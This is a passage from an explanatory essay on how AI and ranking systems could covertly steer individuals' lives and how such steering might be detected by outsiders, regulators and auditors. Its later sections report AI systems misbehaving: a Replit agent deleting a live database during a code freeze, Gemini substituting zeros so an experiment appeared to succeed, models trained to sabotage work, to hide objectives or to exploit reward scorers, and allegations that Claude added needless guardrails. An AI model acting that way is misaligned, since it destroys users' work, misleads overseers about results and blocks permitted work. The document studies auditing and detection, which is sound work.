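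Even this figure is an average. Income rose less after a loan during the recession years of 2008 to 2013, and more when the firm was in a fast-growing industry. The bank decided who got a loan but had no control over whether the firm would find customers. Refusing loans to a group of business owners would therefore lower their average income fairly reliably, but would much less reliably make any particular owner poor.

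### Measuring a firm's power to steer

Both LinkedIn and the bank changed people's outcomes through decisions that were theirs to make. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a general measure of this ability. A firm's performative power is the largest average change in people's outcomes that it could cause by choosing a different action from those open to it. In symbols:

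P = max over f in F of (1/n) Σ E[d(z(u), z(u, f))]

Here F is the set of actions the firm could take, such as the different ways it could rank search results, and f is one of them. The sum runs over n people, each labelled u. The outcome for person u as things stand is z(u), and z(u, f) is what it would be if the firm took action f. The function d measures how far apart the two outcomes are, and E averages over chance. (Strictly, the maximum is a supremum, because there may be no single best action, only a limit that the firm can approach.)

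Because d is a distance, gains and losses do not cancel. If an action takes £500 a year from half the people and gives it to the other half, the average income doesn't change, but P is at least £500. The measure therefore includes the effect of marked-down applicants losing jobs to other people, which a count of jobs would not show.

Hardt and colleagues use the measure, P, to separate learning from steering. A video platform can make more money by predicting better what people want to watch, or by steering them towards videos that are easier to predict and sell advertising on. When P is small, steering gains the platform little. A firm that steers as well as possible outperforms one that only learns from past data by at most 4LP, where L is how strongly the firm's prediction error can respond to a change in people's data.

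In this model, a monopoly that can tailor its decisions to each user has the most power. Competition reduces that power, and two firms with interchangeable services may have none. This is reassuring only if people can see which firm treats them better, as the model assumes. Someone who doesn't know that a lender has given her a lower rating has less reason to try another. Competition between employers also helps an applicant less if the employers all buy their ranking software from the same supplier.

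Testing any one action is enough to set a minimum for P, since the firm could have at least that much effect. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, used this to measure the power of search engines without help from Google or Microsoft. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged search results in about 40 milliseconds, before the page appeared. More than 80 people used it for their everyday searches over five months, and it collected data on about 57,000 queries.

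When the extension swapped Google's first two results, clicks on the original first result fell by 42%. Swapping it with the third result cut its clicks by more than half. Moving it down and adding advertisements or shopping boxes cut its clicks by 66% on searches where such boxes normally appear.

These are shares of the clicks the top result would otherwise have had, whereas P is an average over all searches. If 40 of every 100 searches normally led to a click on the top result, a 42% drop would reduce that to about 23, and P would be at least 0.17. The participants had agreed to install the extension and may not be typical. Still, the effect is large for such a small change, and it would matter to a business that depended on those clicks.

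Influencing what someone clicks is very different from influencing their career, but *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of this field, points out that the same measure works for any outcome and does not require anyone to understand exactly how the market operates. If the outcome z were a member's job a year later, LinkedIn's experiments would give a minimum for the company's power over careers.

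Performative power is much less useful for detecting the steering of one person. If a platform with a million users costs one of them £30,000 a year and leaves everyone else alone, the average change is three pence a year. The definition allows n to be 1, but then no experiment can measure the effect, because nobody can observe the same person's year both with and without the intervention.

### Why one life is hard to predict

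To steer a particular person toward a particular outcome, an AI system would need some idea of where her life is heading and what would change its direction. Attempts to predict individual lives suggest that this is difficult even with a great deal of data.

The best-known attempt to predict life outcomes is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The challenge used data from a study that had followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000. In it, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes, including the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction. Salganik and colleagues found that the best predictions were not very accurate, and only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model.

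To predict grades at 15, the teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child, collected from birth to age nine. The best model's average squared error was 19% lower than that from guessing the average grade for every child. Measured in grade points, its typical error was still about 90% as large as the error from guessing the average.

To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They divide the error of any prediction into two parts:

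expected squared error = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

When a model makes a prediction f(X) of a person's outcome Y from everything recorded about them, X, its error has two parts. The first, irreducible error, is how much people with identical records still differ in what happens to them. The second, learning error, is how far the model's prediction is from the true average for people with that record. Training on more cases reduces only the learning error. Recording more about each person can reduce the irreducible error, but the number of possible records then grows so quickly that the model may need far more cases to learn from.

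Some of the irreducible error came from events after the last survey. One girl's father died, her mother became depressed, and her grades collapsed. A boy called Charles attended an online school. For one term he worked in the basement, where he often played video games, instead of in the dining room, where his parents could see him. His grade average that term was 1.75, compared with a prediction of 3.15. His mother then said "no more downstairs", and his grades recovered.

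Charles's term in the basement is evidence for both sides. A minor change in where he sat seems to have lowered his grades by more than a full grade point, so small interventions can clearly have large effects. But the researchers learned this only by talking to him afterwards, and a system trying to lower his grades would have had to predict the basement's effect. His mother also noticed and put a stop to it.

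The Challenge tested methods and data that are now several years old. Companies and governments have records on far more people than any survey covers. Lundberg and colleagues cite life2vec, a model that uses such records to predict people's lives from sequences of events. They warn that these records may contain less useful information than a good survey, but they consider the question open.

High accuracy can be misleading when an outcome is rare. Only 6% of families in the Challenge's training data had been evicted, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, a 2025 reanalysis. A model that predicted "no eviction" for every family would be right 94% of the time but would identify nobody at risk. Scores on the Challenge's measure are also hard to compare between outcomes that are not equally common.

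Newer models may be able to use information that surveys leave out. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* (2025) reports good results from essays by people born in Britain in 1958. That is some reason to expect prediction to improve, especially for systems that read a person's emails or conversations. But schooling has changed a lot since they were at school, and a model that predicts education well may not predict which job or partner someone will end up with.

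Even an excellent forecast would not be enough for precise steering, which requires knowing what would happen after an intervention. A forecast covers only what is likely to happen if things go on as they are. A model might correctly predict from an essay that a girl will leave school early without identifying anything that would keep her there.

### Blocking an outcome and correcting course

One reply is that a system can block something in a person's life without foreseeing how that life will go. Suppose a woman must pass five steps to get a job at a certain firm, from seeing the vacancy to the final interview, and has an 80% chance at each. Her overall chance is 0.8^5, or 33%. A system that controls only the shortlist can reduce it to zero by leaving her off. If the system instead guarantees her a place on the shortlist, her chance rises only to 0.8^4, or 41%.

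The reply is right about narrow outcomes like this one. The system only has to recognise her when she applies, and doesn't need to understand how her career works. A bank can just as easily make sure she never gets one of its loans.

Blocking a broader outcome is harder because there are more ways to reach it. The job seeker with 50 applications and a 2% chance at each would still have a 40% chance of an offer if half the employers rejected her automatically, and an 18% chance if 40 of them did. To keep her out of work, a system would need to control nearly every employer she might try. She might also apply to more places if months pass without an offer, even if she never suspects the reason. With the milder cut to a 1.6% chance per application, she could restore her original chance of an offer by sending 63 applications instead of 50.

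Blocking one path in a person's life doesn't determine what happens instead. A woman who can't get work as an accountant may end up unemployed, or become a teacher and like it better. Someone who only wants to keep her out of accounting may not care which, but someone who wants her to have a particular life would have to do more than block one career.

The more serious reply is that a system could keep watching and adjusting. A thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees without a weather forecast, because it measures the temperature and responds. Lundberg and colleagues themselves suggest that predictions over very short periods, such as a day, may be an exception to the general difficulty of predicting people's lives. A system that only has to predict the next day could avoid most of the difficulty of predicting the next five years.

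Suppose that chance moves a customer's savings up or down by about £100 in a typical month, and that her bank's software is meant to keep them near £2,000. Without any intervention, her savings after five years would typically be about £775 from where they started, because the combined effect of random monthly changes grows with the square root of time (100 × √60). If the software could use fees and rewards to close a fifth of the gap each month, her savings would typically stay within about £170 of the target, and a typical adjustment would be only about £33. The software would not have to predict anything about her life, as long as it knew her balance and which way a fee or reward would move it.

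Some existing systems nearly have what this requires. A ride-hailing platform records every trip and sets every offer, so it could plausibly hold a driver's weekly earnings near a chosen figure, although the driver could refuse trips or work longer hours. An AI adviser that someone consults every day could also observe a lot about that person, and could use the kind of persuasion that has changed people's choices in laboratory experiments. Hiring software has fewer chances to observe or influence an applicant because it is used only when she applies.

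But the savings example is an easy case for the system. Savings can go up or down by a few pounds, and the effect of a fee is visible at once. Many of the events that matter most in a life happen once and are hard to reverse. If a woman marries someone else or takes a job abroad, there may be no small adjustment that brings her back. Results can also take years to appear, as they did for the business owners, and a system that intervenes again before the results of its last intervention appear may overshoot. Other people make corrections too, as Charles's mother did, and each further intervention adds to the record that someone could later examine.

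None of the field studies tested a system that monitored one person and adjusted its interventions over years, so how well this would work is still debated. It seems most likely to work for quantities that the operator can both measure and change, such as a credit limit or weekly pay. A platform might keep a driver's earnings near a target for a long time and still have little influence over whether he saves the money, retrains as an electrician or moves back to his home town.

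## Detecting steering from outside the system

When a platform keeps a driver's pay near a target, the driver can see what he earned each week but not what he would have earned without the intervention. Outsiders can't tell much about steering from a single outcome, so they have to compare many, and they need more to detect smaller interventions.

Suppose ranking software lowers an applicant's chance of a callback from 10% to 8%. Over 50 applications, she would average four callbacks instead of five. But she would get four or fewer 43% of the time if the software treated her fairly, and 63% of the time if it marked her down. Four callbacks are therefore very weak evidence that the software marked her down.

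Statisticians have a rule of thumb for how many applications such a comparison needs:

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

Here n is the number of applications in each of two groups, one that the software marks down and one that it doesn't. In this example, the gap between their callback rates, d, is 0.02, and the average of the two rates, p, is 0.09. The term p(1 − p) measures how much a yes-or-no result varies by chance. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up, where 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real gap.

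Detecting the gap would take 16 × 0.09 × 0.91 / 0.0004, or about 3,300, applications in each group. At 50 a year, the applicant would need 66 years to send one group's worth, and she would still have no second group to compare them with. The rule divides by the square of the gap, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of applications needed.

| Callback rate falls from 10% to | Applications needed in each group |
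|---|---|
| 9% | about 13,800 |
| 8% | about 3,300 |
| 5% | about 440 |
| 0% | about 80 |

The rule is only approximate for the largest gap, but if every employer's software rejected someone, she could reasonably become suspicious within a year or two. She would need some idea of her normal callback rate, though, which she can only guess from people with similar CVs.

### Paired applications and test accounts

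Researchers can create the comparison that the applicant lacks. In a paired test, they write two equally good applications that differ in one trait, such as the name, send both to the same employer and record which ones get a callback. They assign the names at random so that no name always goes with the slightly better CV. Sending both applications for the same vacancy in the same week removes much of the variation that would otherwise hide a small gap in callback rates.

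The best-known example is *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. They answered about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented CVs. Those with white-sounding names got a callback about one time in ten, and those with Black-sounding names about one time in fifteen. The experiment predates AI screening, but the method works whether a person or a program rejects the CV, so it can't show which was responsible. Karvonen and Marks avoided this problem by giving their paired CVs straight to the language models, but their test left out real employers.

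To test a website that responds to what people do, researchers use test accounts, which are automated browsers that imitate users. They give the accounts identical histories except for one feature, have them visit the same pages, and compare what the site shows them. Amit Datta, Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta did this in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (2015). They told Google that half of their simulated users were men and half were women. All of the simulated users browsed job sites and then opened a news site, where the researchers collected the advertisements. Google showed an advertisement for a coaching service for jobs paying over $200,000 about 1,850 times to the men and 320 times to the women.

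Random assignment showed that the gender setting had caused the difference, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Google's software, the advertiser's instructions or other advertisers' bids were responsible. An outside test can often establish that a system treats two users differently without establishing who chose which way to steer them.

Test accounts can also give unstable results. In *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*, Stravato Emes (2026) notes that small differences in an account's settings, the length of its sessions or the first content it sees can lead researchers to quite different conclusions. Recommenders also keep changing, so a finding may be out of date within months. When auditors checked TikTok's compliance with EU law, they could not verify whether the company had changed its system during the period under review.

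### Audits of job advertisements

An outsider can test a platform by buying an advertisement and seeing who gets it. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) studied the role of Facebook's own software by targeting broad audiences and varying the advertisements' content and budget. Both significantly affected who saw the advertisements. Advertisements for lumber industry jobs went mostly to men and those for supermarket cashier jobs mostly to women, although the researchers had requested the same audience for both. They attributed the skew partly to competition between advertisers and partly to Facebook's predictions about whom an advertisement would interest.

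If Facebook shows an ad for lumber work mostly to men, the reason could be that more men are qualified for it. To account for this, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, compared ads for jobs that required the same qualifications at companies with different workforces. One pair of ads was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, where more of them are women. A platform that selected viewers only by qualifications should have shown both ads to about the same mix of men and women. On Facebook, the gap between the two was larger than differences in qualifications could justify. The researchers found no such skew on LinkedIn.

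Both audits are old, and the platforms have probably changed their software since. The campaign group Global Witness later ran a simpler test, which Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the complainants, described in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026). The group took real vacancies from the job site Indeed, gave them neutral pictures and wording, and paid to show them on Facebook. About a week later, it found that the ads for electricians and mechanics had gone mainly to men and those for teachers and hairdressers mainly to women. KVIA, an American television station, reports similar results from the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, Britain and South Africa.

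Two European equality bodies have since ruled against Facebook's owner, Meta. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided on 18 February 2025 that the company had indirectly discriminated by gender when it showed job advertisements to Dutch users. KVIA reports that Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate. Expecting the company to show this helps outsiders, who can measure a skewed result but can rarely see how the software produced it.

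France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). It recommended that Meta make its job advertisements non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report on its measures. Meta rejected the ruling. In the Dutch case, the company had argued that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it.

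Neither body had to find that Meta wanted to keep women out of garage jobs. Bannor says Meta acknowledged at the Dutch hearing that its software uses gender, along with age, interests and location, to choose who sees an advertisement. Whether the skew is learned steering or unintended bias depends on whether it would stop if clicks earned nothing. The test can't settle this because it measured only who saw the advertisements.

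Global Witness examined only gender and age, so its results could not show whether ethnicity also plays a part, as Bannor suspects. The advertisements reached some age groups more than others, but the Dutch institute did not find age discrimination.

### Data that users donate

Real users have long histories that a fake account can't easily copy. In a data donation study, volunteers give researchers their own records, either by installing software that collects what they see or by requesting the data a company holds about them. The Oxford study of 258 Uber drivers used data the drivers had requested from Uber, and found pay patterns that no driver could have worked out from their own trips.

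Donated records have gaps because the company decides what to keep and how to hand it over. Stravato Emes describes TikTok exports that listed the time and link of each video but not the video itself, so once a link expired, nobody could tell what the user had watched. Volunteers may also differ from other users, as the Uber drivers may have.

The records include actual targets of steering if any of them volunteer. But each volunteer's file covers only her own experience, so researchers still need other people to compare her with. Even with 258 drivers, a small cut to one driver's offers could easily look like ordinary variation.

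### Why targeting one person escapes these tests

All these studies look for differences between groups. Suppose ranking software handles 10,000 applicants with a 10% callback rate, and its operator always rejects 100 people on a private list, perhaps because they once complained about an employer. The software would normally produce about 1,000 callbacks. The list removes about ten of them, while luck alone typically moves the total by about 30 in either direction.

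Comparing callback rates for men and women would not reveal the steering if both appear on the list in proportion to their numbers among applicants, because both rates would fall from 10% to 9.9% and the gap between them would stay the same. The same goes for age, race or any other trait that the people on the list don't share. If employers call back ten other applicants instead, the total number of callbacks doesn't change either.

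Invented applicants can't reveal steering that targets a list of particular people, because none of them is on the list. Researchers could send a million paired applications and find equal treatment. Test accounts also miss steering that targets people by their past behaviour, unless the researchers happen to reproduce the behaviour that triggers it.

Group tests can catch individual targeting if the targets have something in common and someone thinks to look for it. If the list consisted of union organisers, researchers could add a union post to half of their invented CVs. But that would work only if the software used the contents of the CVs. An operator who had copied the names from a leaked membership list would escape detection, since the invented applicants would not be among those names.

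### What would catch it

A paired test can be repeated on the person who suspects that a system is targeting her. For each vacancy she applies to, a second application goes in with an equivalent CV under another name. Only pairs in which just one applicant gets a callback are informative. If there are ten such pairs and the second applicant gets the callback in all of them, the chance of that under equal treatment is 1 in 1,024. This could expose a system that always rejects her, but detecting a cut in her callback rate from 10% to 8% would still take thousands of pairs.

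A tester would find a small penalty much sooner from scores than from callbacks. If the software always gives the same CV the same score, one pair is enough to find a two-point deduction. A language model's scores may vary between runs, so the tester can run each CV repeatedly and use the same rule of thumb, with the variance of the scores in place of p(1 − p). For scores that typically vary by three points, the rule gives 16 × 3² / 2² = 36 runs of each CV. Someone with access to the software could do this in an afternoon, but an applicant who never sees a score has no way to run the test.

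Inventing a good double is also hard. The software may recognise the applicant by her career rather than her name, so a double with the same jobs might get the same penalty, and the test would miss it. If the tester changed the jobs, she couldn't be sure the two CVs were equally good. She could try several doubles, each with a different part of the career altered, but that multiplies the number of runs.

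A regulator could also require the operator to send a random 5% of applications to a ranker that can't see who the applicants are. If the 100 people on the list each applied 50 times, about 250 of their 5,000 applications would go to the blind ranker. Suppose 10% of those led to callbacks, compared with 2% of the rest. By the rule of thumb, detecting that gap takes about 140 applications in each group, so 250 would be enough.

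But the investigators would have to know which 100 people to compare. Across all 10,000 applicants, the effect would again be too small to notice. A whistleblower or a cluster of complaints might supply the names. Without such a lead, investigators would do better to look at individual cases than at averages. They could rank every past application again with the names removed and list the people whose places changed most. If the software had recognised the 100 by name, they would stand out even with an average change of zero.

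To detect steering, outsiders would need a record of each decision, including the information that went in, the score, the software version and its instructions. Only the operator has these logs, which also make it possible to test the model itself. Outsiders need either the operator's cooperation or a legal right to see them.

### Access under the Digital Services Act

Researchers who wanted a platform's internal data used to depend mostly on the company's cooperation. The analysis of LinkedIn's contact suggestions, for example, was possible because LinkedIn staff took part. The EU's Digital Services Act now gives researchers a right to data from the largest services. The European Commission can designate a platform or search engine as one of these services if 10% of the EU's population visits it each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). LinkedIn and Meta's platforms are on the list,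 and the Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026.

The right has two parts, both in Article 40. One covers data that anyone can see on a platform, such as public posts. In December 2025, the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing this access. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) report in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that X had accepted only 4.7% of requests. They also describe how a Berlin court ordered X in February 2026 to give the campaign group Democracy Reporting International access for research before the Hungarian elections. The ruling confirmed that researchers can enforce this right in the courts of the country where they are based.

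X has since promised free access and faster decisions, and the Commission accepted its plan in July 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance* reports that X has six months to carry out the plan and that an EU advisory board called the plan as a whole insufficient. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers*, doubts that the change will last, citing a tracker of researchers' correspondence in which X had not granted any applicant direct access.

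Public posts are of limited use for detecting covert steering. They don't show, for example, which vacancies a platform showed to one woman and withheld from another. Researchers need non-public data for that, which they can request under the second part of Article 40, in full effect since October 2025. They apply to a national regulator, which checks the project and can then order the platform to provide the data. Most cases end up in Ireland, whose regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

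National regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Four months later they had approved none, according to a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller that Bruns (2026) recounts in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*. Some delay is to be expected, because the procedure is new and can take up to 175 working days by the calculation in Tech Policy Press' *Time to Deliver*. Still, nearly a year after this part of the Act took effect, it had produced no data that could reveal steering.

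If regulators start approving applications, the most useful data may come from the platforms' own experiments. Bruns reports that while the EU was drafting the rules, researchers asked for records of A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users different versions of a feature. Such records would let outsiders measure the effect of an intervention without running their own experiment, much as the LinkedIn study did. However, researchers have to know what to ask for, and platforms' data catalogues are still superficial.

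Even full access would not provide all the evidence. Stravato Emes points out that platform data can show what a system did but not how it affected people. A log might show that LinkedIn stopped showing a woman accounting jobs in March. To find out whether she earned less the next year, researchers would have to link the log to a survey or to tax records, which raises privacy problems of its own.

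The law also grants access only for research on "systemic risks", meaning risks to the EU as a whole from how a service works. These include discrimination, so a study of whether job advertisements reach women should qualify. A researcher studying whether a platform was holding back one named person would have a much weaker claim. She could perhaps study instead whether the platform's software can single people out, and request a large sample of individual decisions without names.

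Many of the systems that matter most to people's lives fall outside Article 40, which covers only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants to thirty employers has only thirty customers, however many applicants the software scores, and a bank's credit model is not an online platform. An outsider who suspects either system of steering people has no right under Article 40 to see its data.

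## Detecting steering from inside the system

Unlike outsiders, the company that sells the ranking software and any auditor it lets in can examine the decision logs, changes to the code, the instructions a language model receives, and the model's written reasoning and internal activity.

### What the records can reveal

With decision logs, an auditor can rerun the ranking of past applications without the names and see whose places change. Customers can use logs too. An AI director at the chip company AMD studied 6,852 sessions with Claude Code and reported faults on 2 April 2026, according to a personal blog, rentierdigital's *Claude Code Was Broken for 6 Weeks*. Anthropic confirmed them three weeks later. Those were bugs, but the same kind of record could reveal steering. But a log contains only what somebody decided to record. If the software also looked an applicant up in another database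 and the log leaves that out, the rerun may give a different rank for no visible reason.

The history of the code shows when a rule appeared, and an auditor can run the software with and without it. This was the strongest evidence in the Keeper case. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn't Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports that the same rule also discarded preferences about features the software didn't track, such as freckles, which complicates the accusation that Claude was imposing an ideology. But someone has to read the changes, and no person at Keeper had read every line. The code also won't reveal a direction that a model learned in training, because that direction is spread across billions of numbers in the model.

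A model's instructions can prove steering when the deployer ordered it, as the dating-app studio did. The auditor needs the exact text the model received for a given request, because a company can add to the instructions before they reach the model. Harmless instructions don't rule out steering, because a model that has learned to steer people in a particular direction can do so without being told to.

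Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can reveal an aim that appears in neither the instructions nor the answer, but it can also omit the factors that determined the answer.

A model's internal activity might reveal an influence that the model never states. Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and gender in the activation vectors of hiring models whose explanations mentioned neither. However, they knew which traits to look for. An auditor who doesn't know the hidden objective has to pick it out from a huge amount of unrelated activity.

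### Searching the answers

A bank's chatbot may produce more answers in a day than its staff could read in a year, so it is tempting to have another language model check them. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, tested how well this works. They sorted what they call hidden intentions into ten categories:

- strategic vagueness
- false authority
- excessive caution
- invented consensus
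- unsafe code
- commercial manipulation
- political manipulation
- selective agreement and flattery
- emotional manipulation
- disinformation and bias

To test whether real models do these things, the researchers wrote five prompts for each category and gave them to three publicly available models. Every model produced at least one answer that fitted the category. This is weak evidence of hidden aims, because the researchers chose prompts likely to draw out the behaviour. One of their examples of commercial manipulation is a small DeepSeek model writing "Cheapskate Chevrolet" in an answer about cheap cars, which could easily be a mistake.

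For the main test, the researchers set up two small models to show each behaviour on some topics and not on others, so that they would know which answers contained manipulation. They collected answers to 4,000 prompts, half of them steered. Simple classifiers trained on such answers often failed when a behaviour appeared in a new context. The researchers then used ten language models as judges and added the newer GPT-5.4 for comparison. They either described the behaviour to look for or only asked whether the answer was manipulative. The table gives the average results for four of the judges.

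| Judge | Honest answers flagged, behaviour described | Steered answers missed, behaviour described | Honest answers flagged, no description | Steered answers missed, no description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 19% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 18% | 10% | 27% |
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 3% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 66% | 2% |

Without a description of the manipulation, o3 missed half of the steered answers and Claude Opus 4 flagged two-thirds of the honest ones. Given the definitions of all ten categories at once, o3 still missed a third. Some of the false alarms may have been correct, since an answer could contain a kind of manipulation other than the one on its label. The misses are harder to excuse because the manipulation was overt and fitted into a single answer. Subtler steering over a long conversation would presumably be missed more often.

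Half the answers in this test were steered. In real use the share is probably much smaller, and then most alarms will be false even if the detector is good. Suppose there is 1 steered answer in every 1,000, and a detector catches 95% of the steered answers and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. None of the judges did that well on both counts. The share of alarms that are right is

precision = tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π))

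where π is the share of answers that are steered, t is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of honest answers that it flags. Among 100,000 answers, 100 are steered, and the detector finds 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 honest answers, which is 4,995. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms are right, or 1.9%.

Catching all 100 steered answers would hardly change this figure. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only about one honest answer in a thousand. Running a second detector with the same error rates on the flagged answers would leave about 90 true alarms and 250 false ones, so 27% of the alarms would be correct. But that assumes the two detectors err independently, and two language models may well wrongly flag the same honest answers.

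The problem is much smaller if an auditor can group the answers. Suppose the 100 steered answers are all of one bank's chatbot answers about savings. The detector would flag about 95 of them, compared with about five in 100 at an honest bank. The auditor could then see that something was wrong at the first bank without trusting any single alarm.

### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

Auditors can also question the model itself, but one experiment suggests that this may not be enough. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in the software that scores its answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this objective. Three found it, using the model's internal activity, its training data and tests of its behaviour. The fourth, which had no access to the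 model's internals or training data, did not. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access matters.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent to repeat the exercise thousands of times. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked. The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

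With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. It did well on behaviours that show up in everyday answers, such as flattery and self-promotion. Its best tool raised the overall rate to 58.0%. The tool used another language model to write many varied texts, which the audited model then continued outside the usual conversation format. This can bring out information that a model would not output in its role as an assistant. The variety seems to have mattered, because the agent did no better than with chat when it wrote the texts itself.

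Tools that worked on the model's internal activity did worse than this, though some beat chat on certain models. Sparse autoencoders, which break the activity into features that people can try to label, added little. The success rate fell to 22.3% with a tool that shifted the model's vectors in a direction associated with honest answers. But Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence that the agent failed to use. The agent might rarely run the tool, or be unable to distinguish useful evidence from noise. People with more experience of such tools might use them more effectively, as the teams in 2025 apparently did.

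The 58% figure is probably too optimistic for real audits. The gains were concentrated in models that had acquired their behaviour in one particular way. Every model also had something to find, so the test could not measure how often the agent would have flagged a harmless one.

A third exercise did include harmless models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two that had no such training. An automated agent tested all five on about 700 scenarios. Bowman, who also takes part in Anthropic's audits of new models, then had two hours to pick out the saboteurs from the agent's reports and transcripts. He sorted all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for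 the harmless models.

The automated agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but this evidence got lost among thousands of conversations, many of which contained other erratic behaviour. Bowman found the evidence by reading the worst-scoring conversations. If an audit of hiring software relied on averages, it could miss the 100 applicants on a private list in the same way.

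These saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so the exercise is good evidence only that an audit can catch open sabotage. They also caused much less trouble in work unrelated to Anthropic, so an auditor would have learned little from testing them on general questions. Auditors likewise need to test ranking software on realistic applications.

### Explanations and confessions

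One saboteur model wrote in its reasoning, "my actual hidden goal is to sabotage Anthropic". Nobody had asked about its goals, and Treutlein and colleagues could compare the statement with the model's behavior and how they had trained it. Written reasoning is therefore worth reading, but a model may still be steering people even if its reasoning contains nothing suspicious. The hiring models that treated candidates differently by race never mentioned it in their explanations. A language model produces an explanation much as it produces any other text, by generating words that fit what came before, so the explanation need not give the cause of the decision.

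The reasoning of a model that looks for manipulation can be just as misleading. Srivastav and colleagues read the reasoning of one of their judge models, Qwen QwQ-32B, and found that it often explained manipulative answers away as harmless.

Asking a model what it has done can produce useful leads. In Anthropic's tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro substituted zeros for vectors that an experiment needed and let the run appear successful. It disclosed the change only after being asked directly about its work. An engineer could then check the code for the zeros rather than rely on the model's answer alone.

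A model's account of its motives is much harder to check. In July 2025, an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin. When he questioned it, the agent wrote that it had deleted the data and had "panicked instead of thinking", as Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports. Lemkin could confirm that the records were gone, but not that the agent had panicked, which is an excuse a person might give in that situation. The agent also rated the mistake 95 out of 100 for how catastrophic it was, which is no more informative.

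Models may also confess to things they have not done. Freedom Bunker reports that one user pressed Claude about the Keeper story until it wrote "That was sabotage of that user, full stop", though Claude added that it could not confirm or rule out a motive. That instance of Claude had presumably taken no part in Keeper's work and knew only what the user had told it, so its verdict is not evidence about what happened at the company. Breunig, who has pointed out that chatbots almost always apologise, also thinks questioning one after a frustrating session is a poor way to find faults, according to Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*.

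A confession is weak evidence if an innocent model would often make the same one. Suppose that, under pressure, a model admits sabotage 90% of the time when it has sabotaged the work and 60% of the time when it hasn't. If the chance of sabotage was 1% before the user asked, a confession raises it to only 1.5%. Denials are weak evidence too, since the models in AuditBench usually didn't admit their hidden behaviours.

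### When a rival's model does the audit

Several developers who suspected Claude of sabotage in November 2026 had Google's Gemini 4 Neon review its work. This avoided asking Claude to judge itself, but their requests told Neon whom to suspect, and of what, before it had read any code. Kozloski, for example, described his search as one for "subtle sabotage by Anthropic models". When asked how he had worded it, he said he had simply told Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code.

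Another developer, who posts as Wappy, had Neon review 40 days of Claude's work on software for running AI models. He asked it to find where Claude Opus had put up "unnecessary guardrails, arbitrary blocks, and nonsense", and not to sugarcoat the numbers. Neon classed 142 of Opus's 413 code changes (34%) as "security theater". That figure is almost impossible to interpret without a comparison, because Neon might have flagged a third of anybody's code, including its own, in response to such a prompt.

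Treutlein and colleagues have better evidence that the question affects the result. They gave the same judge model two prompts. When they asked it for any flaw that could indicate sabotage, however subtle, it also flagged some work by harmless models. It never did so when they asked only for clear signs, such as destruction that a mistake could not explain. A request to look for "subtle sabotage" resembles the first prompt, which produced the false alarms.

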